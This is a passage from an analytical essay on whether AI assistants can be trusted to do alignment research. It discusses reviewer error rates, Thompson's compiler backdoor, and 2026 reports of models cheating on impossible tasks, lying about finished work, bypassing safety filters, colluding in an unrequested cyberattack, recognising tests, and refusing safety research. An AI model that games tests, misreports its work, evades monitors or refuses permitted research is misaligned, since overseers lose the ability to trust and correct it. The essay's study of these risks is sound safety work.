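The weakest link in the argument is the second premise. A search for good ideas about alignment is not the same thing as a search for ways to fool the people who judge them. It can turn into one, though, when the judges' approval decides which ideas survive. Suppose that reviewers approve every sound proposal, and that they also approve a fraction e of the flawed ones, because they can't see the flaw. If a fraction s of all proposals is sound, then

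share of approved proposals that are flawed = (1 − s)e / (s + (1 − s)e)

The table gives this share for two standards of reviewing. The numbers are invented.

| Share of proposals that are sound | Flawed share of approved work if reviewers miss 1% of flawed proposals | Flawed share if they miss 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 50% |

Reviewers who miss only 1% of flawed proposals do very well on easy problems. But on a problem so hard that only one proposal in 10,000 is sound, they will approve about a hundred flawed proposals for every sound one. This happens even if nobody is dishonest, because the assistants have to produce many proposals to solve a hard problem, and convincing errors accumulate.

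Supporters can use the same arithmetic to answer this objection. When sound proposals are rare, a tenfold improvement in reviewing makes up for a problem that is about ten times as hard. Experiments can also catch some of the errors that reviewers miss. So the second premise is true of problems where good ideas are much rarer than undetected mistakes, and developers can largely avoid those problems by keeping to easier ones. They can't do so forever, because the plan is meant to solve the hard problems eventually.

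The first premise is true almost by definition, but it does not establish how strong a search a given method can withstand. A method that a superintelligence would break in minutes might hold against an assistant no better than a top human researcher. The objection therefore depends on how the method compares with the assistant, which nobody can determine in general terms.

Dickens rejects the plan without needing any of these premises. He observes that companies intend to solve a problem of unknown difficulty with a technique nobody has ever used, although failure could kill everyone. He compares them to a space agency that wants to reach the moon before anyone has invented metalworking, and that reports good progress because it has switched from maple rockets to oak ones. This is a strong reason not to be confident in bootstrapping. It is less useful for deciding whether bootstrapping is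 better than the alternatives, which is the question for anyone who expects other companies to build superintelligence with even worse methods. Dickens thinks it is a mistake to defend bootstrapping on these grounds, but he still complains that companies do not offer this defence in their published plans. He argues that if they described their own plan as unacceptably risky, everyone could more easily agree to slow down.

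### Who or what would exploit the methods

An assistant might exploit fragile methods on purpose. It would need a hidden objective that lasts from one task to the next, some understanding that its work will affect later models, and the skill to plant flaws that reviewers miss. Carlsmith explains that this is harder to deal with than ordinary reward hacking, because a model that only wants a good score will reveal its misbehavior if a test offers a better score for doing so. A scheming model can pass that test and design its sabotage to stay hidden long after the task is over. It might also hold back its best ideas, which researchers call sandbagging. Scientists are fairly good at judging one another's work, but they have rarely had to do it while a colleague was trying to sabotage the project.

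The third premise, that such an assistant would gain more from alignment research than from other work, is plausible, but the incentive is weaker than the objection suggests. The usual worry is that the assistant would make its successor loyal to itself. To do that, it would have to solve an alignment problem of its own in secret while appearing to work on another. If it couldn't, its sabotage might only produce a successor that shares neither its aims nor its developers'. But even an assistant that couldn't pass on its objectives could benefit by weakening the tests and monitoring that restrain it, which seems much easier.

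Training can exploit the same methods even when no model has a hidden objective. As with the book summary, this only requires evaluators who make systematic errors and enough optimisation pressure to find them. A commenter on *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a post that defends bootstrapping, recalls an early experiment in which a simulated hand was trained on human feedback to grasp a ball. It learned to appear to hold the ball instead, which was easier, and the human graders couldn't tell the difference. The commenter asks readers to imagine the same thing happening with arguments that an alignment plan will work.

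Better monitoring doesn't automatically help, because developers may be tempted to train on what it finds. Yudkowsky warns in *AGI Ruin* that rewarding a model for not setting off a detector of bad thoughts partly improves its thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which training against bad intentions in a model's written reasoning hid its reward hacking without removing it. This danger doesn't depend on what the assistant wants or stands to gain, so evidence that a model isn't scheming does nothing to rule it out.

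Outsiders might also exploit an assistant that is otherwise well behaved. They could plant misleading material in its training data, or hide instructions in the papers and code it reads while it works. Because the outsider searches for the weakness, the risk depends less on how hard the assistant's own task is than on whether the assistant can tell its developers' instructions from text that looks like them, and whether anyone notices when it can't. The third premise makes the assistant a more attractive target, since whoever corrupts it may influence every model it helps to build. Running the assistant without the open internet, which Leike suggests is possible, would help, but it would not remove material already in the training data or in the software that the developers supply.

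### Whether trust has to come first

People often shorten the objection to a dilemma. If developers have an assistant safe enough to trust with alignment research, they must already have solved alignment. If they haven't solved it, they can't trust the assistant, and its research is useless to them.

In a footnote, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* quotes a more careful version of the objection from Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI of merely human ability could not solve alignment. An AI that could solve it would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and nobody should build or trust such an AI before solving alignment. This contradicts the first premise of the case for bootstrapping, that AI becomes useful for alignment research before it can cause a catastrophe.

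The post replies that the dilemma sets the standard for trust far too high. It describes a "god emperor test", which an AI passes if it would keep democratic institutions in charge even when it could do whatever it wanted. Few people would pass. The post's author had a kind and seemingly ethical friend at college who said that, given the option, he would kill everyone and replace them with matter optimised for pleasure. A person like that might still work honestly on a research project for a year. On this view, developers need an AI they can trust with research tasks that take about a year, which is a much lower standard.

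Limiting the task also brings the work closer to what the assistant saw in training. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky mainly worries about alignment that developers instil under safe conditions and then depend on under dangerous ones. An AI that suddenly commands an army faces a situation unlike any it has met before, whereas an AI that has learned to follow instructions on year-long research tasks faces a familiar one when it gets another. The post accepts that this second AI might turn out to be scheming and stop following instructions, but argues that there is no reason to be nearly certain of it.

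The assistant could then help to build one that is trustworthy on two-year tasks, and so on. As stated in the post, this works only if building a trustworthy two-year assistant is itself a task of no more than one year. If the work of extending trust grows faster than the length of the tasks, the process stops.

The dilemma is too simple, because trust comes in degrees, people can restrict it to certain tasks, and they can make up for some missing trust by checking the work. In Carlsmith's example of how trust and checking combine, a police detective believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detective is judging both the story and the suspect, who probably couldn't invent so much consistent detail. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same story would be very weak evidence.

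But the dilemma still applies in a narrower form. Developers have to either check the research or trust the assistant, and on some alignment questions they may not be able to do either very well. Another commenter on the post notes that Anthropic's Claude was still cheating on one-hour programming tasks, where a program can at least check whether it changed the tests. No program can yet determine whether a proposed change to an AI will make it more likely to follow complicated instructions or better at evading oversight.

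Restricting the assistant's task also does not restrict the consequences of its work. An assistant might have no power except to write a report, but the developer might then use the report to train a model that runs on a million computers. The year-long research tasks that the post compares are alike in subject and length but differ in their consequences. Good behavior when little depends on the result is only limited evidence of how an assistant will behave when it is shaping its successor, especially if it can tell the two situations apart.

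A group of assistants may also need to be more trustworthy than any one of them would alone. The post accepts that developers might run thousands of these assistants together, and that the group would be smarter than the smartest geniuses. Its author doubts that a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over. That seems right if the researcher is trustworthy without supervision, but if it isn't, the supervisors would have a thousand times as much to watch.

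### A compiler that reinserts its own backdoor

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem in their own tools. This is only an analogy to AI, but it shows how a flaw can survive when each system builds the next, and how someone found a way to expose it.

A compiler is a program that translates human-readable source code into the machine code that a computer runs. Developers normally use the current version of a compiler to compile the next one, a practice also called bootstrapping. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in his Turing Award lecture how an attacker could abuse this.

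1. The attacker adds a few lines to the compiler's source code. Whenever the compiler translates the Unix login program, it now inserts a backdoor that accepts a password known to the attacker. The source code of the login program stays clean.
2. The attacker adds more lines, so that whenever the compiler translates a compiler, it inserts both sets of extra lines into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this altered source code once, which produces a corrupted compiler, and installs it.
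4. The attacker deletes the extra lines from the source code.

From then on, a programmer can read every line of source code for the login program and the compiler and find no trace of the attack. Recompiling the compiler from its clean source doesn't help, because the corrupted version does the compiling and puts the backdoor back. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself.

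David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, developed a practical test for this attack, which he called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral dissertation. The test requires a second compiler, which need not be fast or efficient but must not contain the same backdoor.

1. The tester uses the second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code. The result is a new compiler. Its machine code will differ from the suspect's, because the second compiler translates in its own way, but it should behave as the source code specifies.
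2. The tester uses this new compiler to translate the same source code again.
3. The tester compares the result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

If the suspect compiler has no backdoor, the two files should be identical, because two programs that behave the same way have compiled the same source code. If it contains Thompson's backdoor, the files will differ. The test works only if the compiler always gives the same output for the same input, and if the suspect came from compiling that source code with itself. Wheeler tried the test on GCC, a widely used compiler, which passed, and on a Lisp compiler with a deliberate backdoor, which failed. The test can't find a backdoor in the source code itself, so people still have to read the code.

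In bootstrapped alignment, the assistant would take the compiler's place, since it helps build the next model. Its research reports and training code would correspond to the readable source code, and a misaligned assistant to the corrupted compiler. People might read the reports and find nothing wrong, but a second assistant from another developer could repeat part of the work. For example, if the first assistant writes a program to remove dangerous documents from the training data, the second could write its own program to the same specification, and people could examine every document on which the two programs disagree. The second assistant wouldn't have to be better than the first, provided it could do the task and didn't share the flaw. This is quite close to Wheeler's method, because the two programs are supposed to give the same answer.

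For the model itself, nobody has a readable text from which its motives should follow, as a compiler's behaviour should follow from its source code. Two training runs can also produce quite different networks when nobody has tampered with either, so a difference between them doesn't prove tampering. Developers could compare behaviour instead, but two models that behave the same on every test may behave differently in a situation that nobody tested.

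A suitable second assistant may also be hard to find. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so they may have the same flaws. An older model that developers trust more might not be able to do the research. Yudkowsky adds in *AGI Ruin* that AIs with quite different aims could still co-operate against the people who use them to check each other. One form of this co-operation would require the AIs to verify each other's commitments. He thinks AIs of human-level intelligence can't do that, so this form is less of a worry for the first assistant than for later generations.

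The analogy is too gloomy in one respect. Thompson's attack works because somebody wrote it to copy itself exactly. A flaw that arises by accident in training has no such mechanism, and later training might weaken or remove it. A scheming assistant could be worse than the compiler, though, because the compiler can respond only to patterns that its author foresaw, while an assistant could change its approach when it learns of a new test.

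### Whether security is the right comparison

Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, thinks that intuitions from computer security transfer badly to machine learning. People try to break into a company's servers, but when developers train an AI to have good values, there is usually no intelligent opponent looking for flaws in their approach. The training process itself doesn't search for ways around their defences. Pope agrees that a misaligned AI would be an opponent once created. But he thinks the real task is to choose a training process that doesn't create one, and that researchers have already made enormous progress on this.

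His evidence concerns pretraining, the general training a language model receives before developers train it for a particular task. A model with little pretraining tends to pick up shortcuts that happen to fit the examples it is later shown. With much more pretraining, it increasingly learns the linguistic rule that the examples were meant to illustrate. The examples are just as incomplete in both cases, but the model has become better at filling the gaps as people would. If this holds for values as well as grammar, incomplete feedback may be less dangerous than security specialists would expect.

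Pope's critics answer that training searches through a vast number of possible programs, and that some of the programs it can produce will think about how to defeat their developers. They conclude that developers need the security mindset when they choose what to train for, before any opponent exists. Pope also considers the security mindset a terrible way to give a child good values, whereas one critic recommended thinking about childproofing.

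Pope is right that a training process has no intentions, but this doesn't answer MIRI's claim that selection alone is enough to cause trouble. His evidence does suggest that selection often produces the intended behaviour, because a well-prepared model learns it more easily than it learns a trick. How far this protects a research assistant depends on the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated often on impossible coding tasks, but those results are a poor guide to ordinary work. However, an unsolved alignment problem may also be too hard for the assistant working on it.

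Carlsmith's reply concerns only assistants that exploit the methods on purpose. He finds it plausible that the first AI systems able to do top-level alignment research won't be schemers. He thought it quite unlikely that the models of 2025 were scheming, and if AI develops quickly, the first assistants may come from similar training. A scheming AI would need its own long-term objectives, the ability to plan for them, and a good understanding of its situation. Alignment research has a long-term goal, but each assistant could work on a short, limited task. Carlsmith also asks how much an AI needs to know about the wider world to study a neural network's internals.

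Some of this has become less reassuring. Developers are building agents for longer tasks, and *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* defends bootstrapping by relying on assistants that can handle year-long research tasks. An assistant that studies how to detect scheming will also learn much about how developers detect it, and a schemer would need that kind of knowledge about its own situation. Developers could keep such projects away from assistants that do other work, though this would slow the work somewhat. OpenAI's models also attacked Hugging Face without having been shown to be scheming, so an absence of scheming is not enough to make an assistant safe.

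Some people think that any AI able to do science at the level of top human scientists will scheme, perhaps because it will reflect on what it really wants and find that this differs from what people want. Carlsmith observes that this view implies strong predictions about how much science AI can do without scheming. Developers can test those predictions as assistants take on more of the research, but only as far as they can detect scheming.

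Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to detect or prevent scheming even if these systems would scheme by default. They can study the conditions that produce scheming in experiments, look for signs of it inside the network, and use weaker AI systems to speed up both kinds of work. Carlsmith also considers getting useful research from an AI that developers presume to be hostile, but he calls this very dangerous and thinks developers should first look for a different plan.

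## How well current methods hold in models that do research

AI companies already use their models for research and publish some of what goes wrong, mostly in system cards, the reports they release about their tests of a new model. The models often cheat when they can't do a task honestly, and they occasionally overstep their instructions in ordinary work. There is much less evidence that they would sabotage safety research for a purpose of their own, partly because such sabotage is hard to test for.

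### Cheating on tasks with no honest solution

On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 each tried to cheat in 45% of attempts. When Anthropic added an instruction not to cheat, Opus 4.6 still cheated in 37.5% of attempts, but Opus 4.7 in only 12.5%. These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which is consistent with 40 attempts per figure, so small differences may be due to chance.

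Across the three versions, the model's default behaviour stayed the same, but it followed the instruction better. That improvement is useful in a research assistant because developers can put the instruction in every prompt. It helps less with forms of cheating that the instruction doesn't describe, and cheating in one attempt in eight is still a lot for work that people find hard to check.

Bowkis and colleagues compare the Claude figure with one of 29% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. The model lied about having completed it in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. On Apollo's other tests of covert action, GPT-5.5 did nothing deceptive. Anthropic counted attempts to cheat and Apollo counted false reports, so we can't tell from the two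 figures which company's model is more honest.

### Misbehaviour in ordinary work

Impossible tasks show a model at its worst, but OpenAI also estimated how GPT-5.5 would behave in its employees' everyday coding. It cut off records of real sessions partway and had the model continue them in a simulation where it could do no damage. An automated monitor rated the model's last turn for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. The simulation was fairly convincing, since another model asked to pick the real session out of a pair was right only 52.5% of the time.

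The monitor rated 0.01% of GPT-5.5's turns at level 3 and none at level 4. GPT-5.4 had the same rate at level 3, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse in several milder categories. It sometimes treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what it could change, or acted when the user had only asked a question.

These numbers depend on what the monitor can detect. When OpenAI ran it on 21 real transcripts that staff had rated level 3, it gave them at least a 3 97.6% of the time. OpenAI then removed each known category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, one at a time, to simulate misbehaviour that nobody had foreseen. The monitor still gave 95% of the serious cases at least a 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts at levels 3 and 4, so they might have missed most of these cases. OpenAI is adding further stages to flag unusual cases with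 lower ratings for human review.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 tasks taken from OpenAI's employees. OpenAI's examples include uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results. OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to overeagerness to finish the task.

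A rate of 1 in 400 is low for a single task, but a research programme contains many tasks. If the rate applied independently to each, a project of 400 tasks would have a 63% chance of at least one such case, and a programme of 10,000 tasks would have about 25. An invented result could also do harm beyond its own task if later experiments relied on it.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 tried to bypass safety filters or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's because a completion is a single response, and an agent may need many of them for one task. If a task took 100 completions, a rate of 0.01% per completion would amount to about 1% of tasks. Anthropic adds that Claude made these attempts to complete the user's task, not to pursue an independent goal, and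 that its monitoring found no sandbagging.

Alignment research consists partly of building restrictions for AI agents, so an assistant that treats restrictions as obstacles to finishing its work is poorly suited to it, whatever its motives. An overeager assistant is still easier to deal with than a scheming one.

### From cheating to wider misalignment

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that models can become severely misaligned, beyond the tasks where they cheat, when they learn to hack rewards in the environments developers use to train their products. This wider misalignment can arise without anyone deliberately training for it. Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy. Developers tell the model during training that a particular kind of cheating is acceptable there, which makes it less likely to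 learn that it is a dishonest model in general.

A 2026 study at Anthropic links reward hacking to attacks on computer systems. Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus. The starting model never carried out an unauthorised cyberattack before it learned to hack rewards, so they consider reward hacking a plausible cause of the misalignment behind recent security incidents. Their experiment can show what this kind of training may do to a model, but not what happened in models with a different training history. The researchers also warn that reward hacking is very hard to eliminate from large-scale reinforcement learning and will probably become harder to eliminate as models improve.

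Training directly against deception has greatly reduced it in tests but not eliminated it. In 2025 Apollo Research reported that such training cut the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, across 26 tests that differed from the training tasks. In rare serious cases the models still acted covertly, sometimes after reasoning about the rules that forbade it. The tests count only detected covert actions, so some of the improvement could have come from better concealment.

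### Tests for sabotage of safety research

The British AI Security Institute has tested directly for the behaviour that would most damage bootstrapping. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models play a research assistant inside a leading AI company. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

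Another AI model ran each test, playing the user and inventing the results of any commands that the assistant gave. The researchers modelled the setting on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and they varied four features of the task:

- its purpose, such as making a model less inclined to protect itself from being changed, or simply better at mathematics;
- the work involved, such as writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor;
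- whether the model under study was the assistant itself or a different one;
- whether the assistant worked alone or with a user.

In each scenario, the assistant could do the job badly on purpose to keep the other model, or itself, closer to the assistant's own values. An automated grader flagged a small number of cases as sabotage. People reviewed a sample of these and judged every case in the sample a false alarm, usually because the assistant had a reasonable explanation for an imperfect choice.

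The testers found far more open refusal than sabotage. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often declined to help with safety research on the grounds that it was inappropriate. One such objection was that a model's self-preservation is valid in some circumstances. They also objected to taking part in their own training without proper human approval. How often they refused depended most on the purpose of the research. Overall, they refused about as often when the assistant itself was the model under study as when it was not.

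Refusals also interfered with the institute's real work. Sonnet 4.5 once declined to help format the descriptions of these scenarios because the research involved deception. In another case, both Claude models refused to edit transcripts for an experiment on awareness of being tested. Sonnet agreed after a researcher wrote out why the work was important, but Opus still refused.

An assistant that openly refuses is much safer than one that pretends to help, because people know the work hasn't been done. But refusals based on the aim of the research could leave a gap in the projects that bootstrapping needs. If developers train the refusals away, they will also have to check that the model hasn't started quietly underperforming instead. In the tests where the assistant worked alone, both Claude models frequently reported that they had finished the task when they hadn't attempted it, which is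 a mild warning sign.

GPT-5.5 is more capable of sabotage than its predecessors. Apollo gave it a mean score of 0.67 on tests of sabotage ability, compared with 0.61 and 0.55 for the strongest earlier versions in the comparison. It also outscored humans on every hard task for which Apollo had human scores. Finding no sabotage in real projects would be only modestly reassuring, because *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors did little better than chance at telling sabotaged research from honest research.

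### When a model knows it is being tested

A scheming model would have reason to behave well in a test and wait for a better opportunity. Souly and colleagues therefore measured how often the models noticed that they were being tested. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. The figures for Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning.

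They also asked the Claude models outright to tell tests from real use. On everyday coding tasks, the simulation was good enough that even the best model was right only 62% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The models did much better on the sabotage scenarios, often because the situation seemed unusually sensitive, which a better simulation won't change. However, if real safety research looks equally sensitive, models will suspect a test there too, so their behaviour in tests may still be a fair guide to their behaviour in real research.

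A simple calculation shows how much awareness could matter. Suppose a scheming model would sabotage a fraction r of the tasks that it takes for real work, but recognises a fraction q of tests and behaves well in those. If it recognises or misses each test independently, then

P(no sabotage in n tests | scheming) = (1 − r(1 − q))ⁿ

The figures below come from applying Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to invented inputs. In this example, r = 10%, n = 100, and the developer initially puts the chance that the model is scheming at 10%. We also assume that a model that isn't scheming always passes and that graders catch all sabotage.

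| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance that a scheming model passes all 100 | Probability of scheming after 100 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.003% | 0.0003% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 0.07% |
| 90% | 37% | 3.9% |
| 99% | 90% | 9.1% |

A hundred clean test results are still excellent evidence if the model recognises half of the tests, but almost worthless if it recognises 99% of them. If one clue lets the model recognise every test, running more of them won't help.

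The share of tests in which a model mentions testing is a poor estimate of q. A model might recognise a test without mentioning it. It might also mention the possibility but carry on as if the task were real, which Souly and colleagues often saw. Published rates also differ. The GPT-5.5 system card reports 22.1% for GPT-5.5 on Apollo's tests, while Forkast, a trade publication, reports 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These numbers can't be read as a trend without knowing how the versions and tests differed.

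Apollo's sandbagging results for GPT-5.5 illustrate how hard it is to judge a model's honesty when it suspects a test. When the model had an incentive to score below 50% on a test, it still scored 99.6%, which looks honest. But in 52% of these samples it gave clear signs of suspecting an alignment test, compared with none when the incentive was absent. It may have been honest because it recognised what Apollo was testing, or it may have been honest regardless.

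A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make it look worse than it is. Anthropic recreated a security incident involving its model Claude Mythos 5 and ran two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, through the simulation. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, but still at what the company calls "concerning rates". They always stated that the environment was simulated before taking those actions, so they might have held back in a real one. But Mythos 5 did real harm in the original incident, and a model's belief that nothing is at stake offers little protection if that belief can be wrong.

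### Failures outside the tests

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The attack on Hugging Face the same month also began in a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI says an internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible. The models were running under reduced safeguards and communicated through unauthorised channels.

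METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main goal seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

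The incident is weak evidence of how often a well-supervised research assistant would do such a thing, because the safeguards were reduced and the task was to attack computers. It is better evidence about groups, because hundreds of agents joined an attack that no one had asked for. Their goal was related to their score and much smaller than turning on their developers, which defenders of bootstrapping doubt a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly do. Agents that communicate may misbehave together, so developers who plan to run thousands of assistants in parallel can't estimate the total risk by multiplying the risk of one assistant by the number of copies.

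A less dramatic episode is more relevant to research work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long, open-ended tasks. A limited number of staff had begun to use the model when it failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests hadn't captured, so the company withdrew access. It built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training, and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access.

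OpenAI regards this as support for deploying models gradually and learning from experience. That is a fair reading, since people noticed the problem and had time to respond. But the tests had missed it, and staff found it only by using the model. Finding problems through use works when users can see the failure, and they might not see a subtle error in a safety experiment.

### How aligned the current models are

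Researchers who look at this record disagree more about future models than about current ones. Leike thinks models are becoming more aligned with each version. He argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models advance.

Anthropic's own results partly support him. Opus 5 is the company's most aligned model so far on its automated audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on a range of measures. But it tried to get round restrictions about as often as Mythos 5 in monitored internal use, the only measure of real use that the company compares. On several measures, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 each overstepped more than the version before.

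Some researchers have greatly lowered their estimates of the risk from AI. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at Redwood Research, left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work.

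Garriga-Alonso argues that models learn a good understanding of human values from the text they are trained on. Researchers once feared they would have to teach this by trial and error. He also argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and recover, because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. He bases this last claim on the cost of new models, how fairly slowly they improve during training, and how smooth progress has been so far. If he is right, developers can reasonably start with a fragile method. His argument is weaker for hidden failures, since developers can learn only from mistakes they have found.

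Hubinger also considers most current models "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a median human if he had to pick one. But he remains very worried because he thinks the hard problems have barely appeared. People can still work out what a model is doing by reading its transcripts, and the misaligned behaviour found so far has been easy to recognise, often because the model wrote down its bad intentions.

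He gives two reasons why this may change. The characters a model can play depend on its abilities. A weak model imitates a superintelligence badly, so training favours simpler characters, including the crude villains of science fiction. A stronger model could play a superintelligent character well, and if that character were misaligned, it would hide its misalignment much better.

Hubinger worries more about training on tasks that take a long time and affect the world, such as running a company. Gathering resources and influence helps a model succeed at these tasks, so training rewards it, and enough of this training could produce an agent with lasting goals of its own. Such an agent would want to appear aligned so that training didn't change its goals, and training based only on results would then not correct them. In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem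 at 20–25%. He put the chance for misalignment from general pretraining at 5–10%, and has since lowered that second estimate to 1–5%.

In November 2025 he wrote that developers weren't yet doing much of this long-term training. OpenAI's long-running model, which came eight months later, is a step toward it, although long technical tasks differ from pursuing goals in the wider world. Its failures are consistent with his warning but are not evidence of hidden goals.

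Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic scalable oversight methods have worked better than he expected. But he expects many things to break down once models are far beyond human ability. His view is compatible with bootstrapping, because the optimists may be right about the first assistant even if Hubinger and Greenblatt are right about its successors.

### How long the methods have held

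A method needed only until better ones arrive can fail occasionally, as long as people notice each failure before they build on the results. By this standard, current methods have done fairly well in everyday coding and experiments. Serious misbehaviour was rare, and OpenAI could correct its long-running model well enough to put it back into limited use. But this record is biased in the methods' favour, because it leaves out failures nobody noticed.

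Alignment has also varied between versions. OpenAI published its GPT-5.5 system card on 23 April 2026, and GPT-5.6 became publicly available eleven weeks later, on 9 July. At that pace, developers would replace their assistant four or five times a year, and each replacement could be worse at something its predecessor did well. They would need to repeat their tests each time and find new ones for abilities the old tests didn't cover.

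Hubinger calls it "a very good plan" to get as far as possible before the hard problems arrive and then use the best available model to solve them. He still thinks people should work on those problems now. Alignment research will probably still need a lot of human work when they arrive, and people who have never tried to solve them will struggle to direct the model or judge its work.

Developers might even have to solve some of these problems to align the assistant. Hubinger suggests making sabotage as difficult as possible, so that developers can get useful work from a somewhat misaligned model for a while longer. We can't tell from the failures of 2026 how much longer, because people could still recognise those failures by looking at what the models had done.

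## Checking alignment research that people could not have produced

Research is harder to judge than the failures of 2026 were, because the reviewer doesn't know in advance what the right answer looks like.

Suppose an AI assistant proposes a training method that should keep the next model honest. It submits a report, its code and the results of experiments on a smaller model. A reviewer can run the code, repeat the experiments and check the statistics. But she also has to decide whether the experiments measured honesty or only good behaviour on honesty tests, and whether a method that worked on a small model will work on a larger one. She has to decide before the developer trains the next model, so she can't use that model's behaviour as evidence. If the assistant is as good as its developer hopes, she also couldn't have come up with the method herself.

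### Whether judging is easier than inventing

Leike's 2022 proposal relied on the idea that evaluation is often easier than generation. He found it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea was promising than to think of a good one. In mathematics, finding the prime factors of a very large number can be practically impossible, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying them. Carlsmith uses this as an example of a check that works no matter who or what produced the answer.

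Readers of Leike's proposal disagreed about whether good alignment research is easier to recognise than to produce. One critic objected that developers who select strategies because they look promising to a human reviewer will also select strategies that fool the reviewer. Another commenter was unsure how serious this problem would be. People recognise good work in mathematics, physics and computer science far more easily than they produce it. In some other fields everything depends on complicated judgements, and alignment seemed to be somewhere in the middle.

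The critic replied that evaluation is easy in mathematics and physics because researchers there have exact formulations of what they study, which alignment researchers lack. Nobody can define honesty in a neural network as precisely as mathematicians define a prime number. The other commenter answered that people would also find it easier to recognise a good definition than to invent one.

A third participant brought up AES, a widely used cipher. Cryptographers first had to learn what makes a cipher secure, mostly by discovering ways to break ciphers. He guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth as much effort as learning this. Nobody can yet prove that AES is secure. If alignment is similar, an assistant that produces thousands of training methods won't help much until reviewers know what kinds of failure to look for. Assistants might also help reviewers learn this, since recognising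 a successful attack is easier than thinking of one.

Leike's answer separated two claims. The strong claim is that people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. Missing good proposals matters much less, because a developer can use more computing power to generate more. If the strong claim were true, training the first assistant on human feedback should be enough. Leike thought it was probably false, but he wasn't certain it would be false for the first systems able to do useful alignment research.

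He was more optimistic about a weaker claim, that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gives the example of a model that writes an entire code base. People are bad at finding all the bugs, but if another model points out a possible bug, they can much more easily tell whether it is real.

Using an AI critic works well when the reviewer can settle each point it raises, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes. But if the criticism is that the report's honesty tests don't really measure honesty, it may be as hard to judge as the report.

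### How many accepted proposals would be sound

Some invented numbers show why accepting bad proposals is so much worse than missing good ones. The earlier calculation assumed that reviewers approve every sound proposal. If the reviewer accepts only a fraction a of them, then, with s again the sound share of all proposals and e the fraction of unsound ones that she accepts,

odds that an accepted proposal is sound = s/(1 − s) × a/e

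Suppose 1% of proposals are sound, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the sound ones and 2% of the unsound ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, she accepts 90 sound and 198 unsound, so 31% of the accepted proposals are sound.

Now suppose the developer trains the assistant to win her approval, and its unsound proposals become so convincing that she accepts 20% of them. She still accepts 90 sound proposals, but also 1,980 unsound ones, so the share of accepted proposals that are sound falls to about 4%. To her, the assistant seems to have improved a great deal, because she now approves 2,070 of its proposals instead of 288.

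| Reviewer | Sound proposals accepted | Unsound proposals accepted | Sound share of accepted proposals | Proposals needed per sound one accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
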